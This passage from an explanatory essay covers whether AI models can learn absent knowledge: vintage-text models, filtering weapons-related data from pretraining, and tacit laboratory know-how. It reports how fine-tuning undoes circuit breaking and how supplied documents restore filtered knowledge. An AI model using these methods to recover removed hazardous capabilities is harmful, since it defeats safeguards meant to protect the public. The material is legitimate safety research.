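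The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) drew a more negative conclusion in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, arguing that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, and that talkie can't, "not really". He added that the tests only scratched the surface. The tests also gave talkie only a handful of examples and no feedback, whereas a person from the 1930s would have a textbook, months of practice and a computer that reported errors.

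### Repairing software after new training

In a later experiment, *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm gave talkie much more practice by fine-tuning its base model on 100,000 records, each showing a coding agent working on a software bug. A coding agent is a model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The bugs came from *SWE-smith* (2025), a method that can generate hundreds or thousands of practice tasks from any collection of Python code.

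ricdomolm then tested the model on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software. In five runs, talkie fixed 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of them, an average of 4.5%. The modern twin had the same fine-tuning, which ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, describes with its results. It fixed 31, 23 and 23, an average of 5.8%.

The difference of 1.3 percentage points may be due to chance. Two of the twin's three runs only equalled talkie's best run. So a model whose original training included almost nothing about computers learned to repair software about as well as one trained on the modern web, which includes code.

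Earlier practice may still help. Both scores are very low, and a test too hard for both models can hide a real difference between them. Other models have done far better after similar fine-tuning. The best model in *SWE-smith* solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and according to *Training Data for Coding Assistants* it needed only 5,000 examples. It started from Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained heavily on code.

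Size alone probably doesn't explain this. In *mini-coder*, an earlier project by the same developer, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on a version of the same benchmark. The Qwen model had four times as many training records as talkie, but less than a third as many parameters. The Qwen models had probably also been pretrained on far more code than talkie's twin, which was trained on general web pages. Ordinary web text may give a model a much smaller head start than extensive training on code.

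Talkie also trained on a substantial amount of new data. The 400,000 records in *mini-coder* came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's records were about as long on average, it trained on roughly 1.4 billion tokens of software repair, equal to about half a percent of its original training data.

The experiment is good evidence that a model with little or no earlier exposure to a field can learn a skill in it from new examples. It doesn't test whether a model can work out the skill without examples, because the training records showed other models doing the job. When talkie had to rely on a few examples in the prompt, it managed only one-liners and small edits.

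### Working out later science

Vintage models can also test the second view, that a model can rebuild whatever follows from principles it knows. The best test cases are discoveries that scientists made soon after the cutoff, when most of what they needed was already in print.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is an attempt at this for early modern physics. Hla first trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts. Hla then fine-tuned it on physics examples and used reinforcement learning. The version in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* trained on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. The model had to reason about why the old theories failed.

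In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries energy in packets of size

E = hf,

where f is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. An electron that absorbs one packet gets the same energy however many other packets arrive. A model that reached this idea from pre-1900 text alone would be strong evidence for the second view.

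Hla's model scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But these results are weak evidence of rediscovery, because the model had help from outside its old text. The prompts pointed to the observations that overturned the old physics, whereas physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and didn't know which ones mattered. Reinforcement learning also rewarded good physics reasoning. A scorer, whether a physicist or a modern language model, generally needs the modern explanation to recognise such reasoning, so each reward passes on a little information about the answer, like the marks for guesses at the six-digit code.

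Modern text also affected how the model converses. Luo and colleagues report that Hla's instruction tuning used responses that modern language models had written freely. Hla warns readers to expect the reinforcement-learning version to do well only on physics prompts. Before this extra training, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school science test. A model that weak seems more likely to have learned what kind of answer earns a reward than to have derived quantum theory.

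Sloan suggested an easier discovery. In the late 1930s, the engineer Claude Shannon showed that electrical circuits can carry out George Boole's logic, which works with true and false statements. Two switches in a row let current through only if the first *and* the second are closed. Two side by side let it through if the first *or* the second is closed. Switches and Boole's logic were both well known before 1931, and connecting them needs no new measurements. Sloan asked talkie whether circuits and Boole's logic might correspond in any way. talkie answered no, adding that logic does not "admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity".

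This was a single question to a model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, and Sloan says it wasn't a fair test. Still, the question named both halves of the discovery, and talkie rejected the link between them. It had the information needed to derive the link in a sentence or two about switches, but it did not do the reasoning.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Much of what Einstein used was in print by 1911, including special relativity, Riemann's geometry and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The available evidence therefore rules out more theories than the three frames of a falling apple did, so the test depends mainly on reasoning.

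This test would be difficult to run properly. Much of the relevant physics was written in German, and both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text. Leakage would also be a bigger problem here than in the Python test, because a few leaked pages on relativity could reveal the central idea. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become harder to prevent as the collections of old text grow.

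The models are also too small so far. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. The supply of old text is limited, and even the planned models would be far weaker than those that now do research-level mathematics. If one of them failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence of what a stronger reasoner could derive from the same books.

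## What happens when a subject is filtered out of training

A developer who wants a modern model without, for example, knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon can filter the training data by subject, whereas a date cutoff would remove recent material on every subject. Several groups have trained models this way and compared them with unfiltered ones. The filters removed a good deal of factual knowledge, but an Anthropic researcher has said that the company looked into the approach and decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. It isn't obvious why the conclusions differ.

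### How researchers measure the missing knowledge

The main test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions are harmless but cover topics close to dangerous ones, so they test for dangerous knowledge indirectly, without publishing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the biology part of WMDP tests factual knowledge. It doesn't measure whether a model could help with a real project, which might require using tools, interpreting images or working through many steps. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model lacks facts than that it lacks the ability to help.

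Even as a test of facts, the test is flawed because many answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the researchers set those aside and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version.

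They also made a harder version, called a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. For each possible answer a, they calculated

score(a) = log p(a | question) ÷ length of a,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Comparing the options no longer helps, so the model has to find the right answer likely on its own.

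### Removing a subject from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion had a higher share of scientific papers and worked questions.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms that are common in papers on the target topics and less common in other biology. Documents with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a small language model that the researchers had trained to recognise the target material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

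The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage flagged, which was 8% to 9% of documents. The "weak" filter did the same for the web pages but used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 5% of documents. On a set of test documents that included web pages, the first stage flagged 98% of the target material, but more than half of what it flagged was something else, so the filters also removed a lot of ordinary biology.

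| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks that the robust version didn't eliminate, and some from knowledge that got past the filter.

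A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on WMDP's collection of scientific papers, including those used to write the WMDP questions. After 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

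They compared this with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a subject. The effect of circuit breaking disappeared after a little fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not improve the filtered models' scores. The data processing inequality predicts this difference, because unrelated text can undo the scrambling but can't supply the missing information.

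Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not a large amount. Anyone able to run this much fine-tuning could cheaply run more, but the researchers think the shortage of good documents would be a bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, EleutherAI calls the models resistant to retraining but does not claim that they could withstand unlimited retraining.

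The researchers also tried adding false information, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary in the false papers helped the models guess. If so, a small rise on a test like this doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned the facts.

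### Supplying what the filter removed

All of these tests were closed-book. For an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the target topics. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers combine the abstract with knowledge in the weights. This experiment supports the argument that a prompt can restore a concept removed from the training data, such as "tiger".

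The test was easy, though, because the models received exactly the right passage and only had to find the answer in it. A search engine might return the wrong paper, and using a paper in a project takes more than reading it. So the result shows that filtering didn't damage the models' reading comprehension, but it provides little evidence of how much a document would help them with a longer task.

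Circuit breaking did make the models worse at the open-book questions, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down the problem that search tools pose for filtering, because a person who can find a document can also read it without a model. One of them has since called this a mistake, made while thinking of the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026 agents could do much of the work that comes after reading, which saves time even for an expert who could do it alone.

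A developer that runs the model on its own computers could also keep the removed documents in a database and let the model search them only when it is working for a trusted user, such as a biologist whose identity the developer has checked.

### Removing medicine token by token

Suppose a filter for medical text works on whole documents, and an article about indoor farming has one sentence on food poisoning. Deleting the article loses the rest of its text, but keeping it lets some medical content through. Even short passages can matter, as when GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter individual tokens, which can remove the sentence and keep the rest of the article.

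The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove the models' knowledge of medicine but keep their knowledge of biology. They trained a small classifier to mark each token in a collection of educational web pages as medical or not, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both methods harmed knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

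Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford measured how well unfiltered models predicted medical papers after different amounts of training computation. They then found the amount at which an unfiltered model would do only as well as the filtered one:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same prediction error.

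The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. One seven-thousandth of the computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with around 20 million parameters. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the one-seven-thousandth figure probably depends on extrapolating to models smaller than any they trained.

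Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't mean that restoring the missing medical knowledge takes 7,000 times the original computation. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, a leading method for unlearning a subject after training.

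The slowdown increased with model size. Suppose prediction error on medical text falls with training computation C as kC⁻ᵃ for unfiltered models and as mC⁻ᵇ for filtered ones. Setting the two errors equal gives

slowdown = (m/k)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a).

Rathi and Radford found that b is smaller than a, which means the slowdown grows as C grows. But the error of the filtered models also falls as C grows, so a larger filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still perform better on medicine than a smaller filtered model. For misuse, what a model can do matters more than how far it is behind its unfiltered counterpart.

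Filtering acts most directly on prediction error, so the researchers also gave the largest models other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores fell slightly in biology and didn't noticeably change in other sciences or the humanities. The token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's answers.

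When Rathi and Radford deliberately changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that might be medical, but this also removes more harmless text. The researchers add that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses or that a user puts in the prompt.

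Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues proposed in December 2025, lets the model train on the unwanted subject but confines what it learns to a separate part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. In principle, what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject could end up there too, because the model already processes the subject in that part. Rathi and Radford regard this tolerance of bad labels as the main promise of such methods, which don't need an outside classifier to recognise every example. However, anything the model learns about the subject elsewhere in the weights survives the deletion.

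### Precise knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. Groups led by Maini and by Li removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it.

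O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that this applies only to tendencies. If it applied to all subjects, removing dangerous biology could backfire too. Precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model that has not seen them can't produce it. A tendency does not require precise knowledge, so a model can build an insult from words it has seen in thousands of harmless sentences.

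Rathi and Radford's results fit the conjecture. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They think the task was easy for the placeholder model because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut isn't available for toxic text, which mostly uses familiar words in a different context.

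Still, the studies of toxicity and biology used different models, filters and tests, so something other than the subject could explain the difference. Many abilities also don't fit clearly on either side. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability, such as attacking computer systems, when it is closely tied to a useful one, such as defending them.

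### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data with the same number of examples. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered the score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's lead over guessing that remained was

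(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67.

The filter had removed about a third of the measured knowledge. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

Part of the reason this effect looks much weaker than a fall to the level of random guessing is the choice of test. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, including those that models can guess from the options, O'Brien and colleagues' filters lowered the score from 52.8% to about 40%. That removed 42% to 46% of the lead over random guessing, which is not far from the third that Anthropic's filter removed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had less knowledge for a filter to remove.

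Chen and colleagues had trouble finding a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering slightly raised the WMDP score instead of reducing it. The researchers think the cause may be that the test documents, which a language model wrote, were too different from real training documents. They used the smaller classifier alone instead, and didn't test whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the knowledge it removed.

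In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly related to such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check requests and responses while people use the model, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

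Wei limited this to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might make more sense for subjects with few beneficial uses, or for papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing his view. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of terms or several stages of filtering, and how much related knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or longer tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's post did not answer these questions.

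Replacing the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects may reduce the harm to science. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had done this. In his own project, adding extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of useful knowledge. He also proposed training one filtered model for the public, then training a copy further on the removed material for registered users such as biologists. This would cost much less than training two models from scratch.

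They were also considering different situations. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can check what users ask for. A company that has to monitor tool use anyway may see little reason to accept the drawbacks of filtering as well. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't monitor its use, and users can remove its safety training. O'Brien argues that keeping knowledge out of the weights is therefore more valuable in such a model, even though users can still supply the missing documents.

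### Why the results differ

The breadth of the filter probably explains part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford varied the breadth within a single experiment, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Removing more made the models worse at medicine, and eventually worse at other subjects too. In the PaLM translation experiment, the larger model also lost far more ability when the filter removed all non-English text than when it removed only translations. Wei's report that narrow filters had small effects fits these results, and the filters in *Deep Ignorance* were broader than their target suggests.

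It is harder to judge how much useful knowledge a broad filter removes. O'Brien says his models kept most of their school and college biology, while Wei was concerned about the effect on scientists' work. Both could be right, because a model can pass a college exam and still lack what a virologist needs. Comparing the research ability of a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one could settle this, but *Deep Ignorance* didn't test research ability.

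The open-book test is direct evidence that tools matter, because it used the same models with and without the missing information. But tools can't explain the whole disagreement. Wei says they will make an existing problem worse, and the effects of narrow filtering were already small.

Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the medicine experiment, larger models fell further behind models of the same size trained on unfiltered data, while in the PaLM experiment, removing translations hurt the larger model less. One possible explanation is that larger models are better at rebuilding an ability from related material, and the translation filter left far more of this material in place. But the experiments also used different subjects and measures, so they can't show that this explains the difference.

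The largest recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in autumn 2026. The company removed cyber-related data while developing it, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed about twice as many tasks but still solved most of them and did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

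This result agrees with Wei's experience of narrow filters, but it doesn't show that filtering is ineffective for large models. Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skills, which overlap heavily with the skills it wanted to reduce. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* also reports that the removal covered reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage after initial pretraining. If Moonshot left the pretraining data unfiltered, the model could have learned much of the subject from that data.

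Moonshot's test also required the model to carry out tasks, whereas WMDP mainly tests factual knowledge. A filter might remove facts from a model of any size but have much less effect on tasks in which the model can reason, try things and use the results. Current evidence can't separate this explanation from model size, because researchers have mostly given factual tests to small models and long tasks to large ones. Researchers could separate them by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at several sizes, then giving every version both kinds of test.

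Few organisations could afford this at the size of today's leading models, and the ones that could afford it publish little about their filters. OpenAI said it reused GPT-4o's filters when it trained its open-weight model in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that developers often don't document how much data they removed, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

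## Synthesis routes and laboratory know-how

Researchers have mostly tested filtered models on facts, but making a substance or growing an organism also takes other kinds of knowledge. Some of this knowledge follows from textbook principles, and some isn't in any training data because the people who have it never wrote it down.

### The layers of a recipe

Ibuprofen is a harmless example. To make it, a chemist has to know which reactions are possible, which sequence to use, what conditions each step needs and how to do the work by hand.

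The first layer is easy to derive. Atoms don't appear or disappear in a chemical reaction, so a chemist who knows the formulas of ibuprofen (C₁₃H₁₈O₂) and of a starting material can calculate the most ibuprofen that a kilogram of the material could produce. The general rules about which groups of atoms react with each other are in any organic chemistry textbook, so a filter could remove them from the training data only by removing organic chemistry altogether.

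Finding a good route takes a lot of computation. Chemists usually plan backwards. They ask which simpler molecules could have formed the product, then which still simpler ones could have formed those, until they reach something they can buy. If each molecule could have come from 50 different reactions, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, ways to go back six steps. The number of steps matters because losses multiply. If every step converts 90% of its material, a six-step route gives 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the possible amount, while a three-step route gives 73%. Boots, the British company that discovered ibuprofen, first made it in six steps. A three-step process came into use only in the early 1990s, about thirty years after the discovery, although it had always been chemically possible.

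Reaction conditions include the temperature, solvent, catalyst and time. General rules narrow the options but rarely determine one best setting. For example, more heat speeds up a reaction but often produces more unwanted by-products. The yield can also depend on the stirring or on small impurities.

Hands-on technique is mostly skill. It includes noticing that a mixture has turned the wrong colour and knowing what to do about it.

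| Layer | Kind of item | What can supply it if the training data doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Governing principle | Easy to derive | Reasoning |
| Choice of route | Costly to compute | A long search |
| Conditions and yields | Underdetermined | Experiments, or a record of them |
| Technique | Skill | Practice with feedback |
| Suppliers' catalogue numbers | Arbitrary | Looking them up |

The layers depend on each other. A route that looks good on paper is useless if one of its steps doesn't work under any practical conditions, so nobody can be sure a route is right until someone has tried it.

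### Predicting routes and conditions

Chemists have used computers to plan syntheses for decades, and published results suggest that computers predict routes better than they predict reaction conditions. Segler, Preuss and Waller (2018), in *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, trained neural networks on nearly all published organic reactions. One network generated reactions that could have produced a given molecule, another filtered out those unlikely to work, and a search program followed the most promising branches back to available materials. The system found routes for almost twice as many molecules as an older search method, and was thirty times faster. Chemists rated its routes about as highly as published ones, without knowing which were which.

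In *Using Machine Learning To Predict Suitable Conditions for Organic Reactions* (2018), Gao, Struble and colleagues trained a network on about 10 million recorded reactions and had it suggest ten sets of conditions for each new reaction. In about 70% of cases, at least one suggestion closely matched the recorded catalyst, solvent and other reagents. The predicted temperature was within 20 °C of the recorded one in 60% to 70% of cases.

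These two results aren't directly comparable. Chemists judged the routes by reading them, so a route they liked might still fail. Gao and colleagues compared the conditions they suggested with a record of what somebody had done, but conditions that don't match the record might also work.

*Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Beker, Roszak and colleagues, 2022) gives a better reason to think that conditions are harder. The researchers collected more than 10,000 published examples of one widely used type of reaction and trained several kinds of model to predict the best solvent and base. None did significantly better than naming the most popular choices. The researchers suspected that the records reflected chemists' habits and the chemicals they had available, and that the lack of published failures also hurt the models. If so, a larger model trained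 on the same records would have the same problem, because the records lack the information it needs.

Yield prediction depends heavily on the quality of the records. The model in *Prediction of chemical reaction yields using deep learning* (Schwaller, Vaucher and colleagues, 2021) explained about 95% of the variation in yield within a uniform set of automated experiments. It explained between 12% and 20% for reactions from patents, where the records come from many laboratories and leave out many details.

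All of these systems are several years old, and none is a general language model. A current model may also be able to improve its choices by seeing results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this with experiments that switch off genes to find out which ones affect a cell in some way. In each round, a language model chose which genes to test next. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models used the results. This one gave models the list of genes already tested, with or without the outcomes, and found that models from several families chose better when they could see the outcomes. So a model that cannot work out the right conditions may still help someone find them in fewer experiments.

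### A weapon designed on paper

An experiment that began in the spring of 1964 offers some evidence of how far people can get through the layers using only published text. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to know what an "Nth country", the next one to seek the bomb, could do with limited resources. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025), the physicists had a design the laboratory considered "credible" within three years.

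This supports the second view, that a capable reasoner can rebuild what follows from known principles. The physicists didn't have the existing designs, but they had the published physics and knew that such weapons worked.

The experiment produced a document, though, and nobody built or tested the device, so it couldn't show whether the design would have worked or whether the same people could have made the parts. The exercise also left out much of what a country needs to build one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list, including the nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. The participants weren't ordinary members of the public either. One of them, Robert Selden, went on to work with Livermore's own designers. A Lawrence Radiation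 Laboratory document notes that after almost half a year there, he added an epilogue to the report from his new point of view.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case where written sources worked much less well. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. It was small and cheap, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) treats the laser as a good way to study how knowledge spreads, because whether a laboratory's laser worked showed whether it had learned the technique.

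Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several had tried to build one using only written sources, including unpublished reports, but he found nobody who had succeeded that way. The successful teams had visited a working laser, telephoned people who had one, or hired someone from another team. Even this contact often wasn't enough at first. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

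Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

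This kind of knowledge is called tacit. Collins (2001) later defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulas or diagrams. His paper concerns a dispute over Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result, and Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the mistrust that grew in the meantime because some outsiders doubted that the Russian precision was possible.

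MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to the bomb, using the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and making them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

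This conflicts with the Nth Country Experiment less than it seems to. The Livermore physicists produced a design, which can be written down, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were mostly concerned with the work that follows a design and with the judgement of experienced designers. The two would conflict directly only if somebody had tried to build the Livermore design.

### Unwritten and unwritable

Collins' definition covers both knowledge that nobody can write down, which will never be in a language model's training data, and knowledge that nobody has written down yet, which may be there next year.

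The laser is an example of the second. Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained what the unsuccessful builders had missed. The lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame, but someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally leave such a heavy object on the bench. In 1971 it took a visit to pass this on, but it can be written in one sentence and is now in print.

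Some of the missing details were also secrets. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always contained enough to prove that it had built the laser, but never enough for someone else to build one. Other scientists said that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything. The writers could have stated what they left out, so readers' failure to build the laser isn't evidence that the skill was impossible to put into words. Collins noted that a later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the writers to check the tolerances.

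People can also rediscover tacit knowledge by trial and error. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. One British and one French laboratory, which learned by experiment what the papers left out, were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

Claims about the importance of tacit knowledge can also serve the people who make them. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observed that the content and significance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that the disagreements parallel social interests. For example, a weapons laboratory that wants funding to keep its designers has a reason to stress how easily their expertise could be lost.

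These objections weaken the claim that text can never convey laboratory know-how, but they do not refute most of Collins' observations. People with good equipment and relevant training read everything available at the time and still failed. For a language model, the important question is how much of the missing know-how people have since supplied by writing down their mistakes.

### Troubleshooting knowledge in text

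AI models seem to have a good deal of laboratory know-how, at least in virology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) uses questions from virologists about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment had gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, got 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

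High scores have become common among later models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that Meta built mainly for programming. On the 101 questions that don't need an image, the model scored roughly level with the human experts, though no better than other open models. This suggests that a model can learn a lot of practical virology from general training data even when its developer isn't aiming for that.

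The models may have retrieved the answers from theses, forum posts and protocols with notes on common mistakes, or they may have worked them out from general biology, as virologists do with many faults. Nobody can tell which without searching the training data. Filtering dangerous biology out of that data would affect retrieval much more than reasoning.

A written test is also limited to questions whose answers an expert could put into words, so it can show that knowledge once considered tacit can be written down, but it can't measure what remains tacit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. It also says that 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used require images, so text-only scores leave out most of the questions that require visual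 judgment.

ProtocolQA, a similar test from the LAB-Bench set, takes published laboratory protocols and introduces an error, such as a missing step. The model reads a description of the result the faulty protocol would give and picks the correction from a list. A person at a real bench has no such list and doesn't know that there is exactly one error.

### A trial with 153 novices

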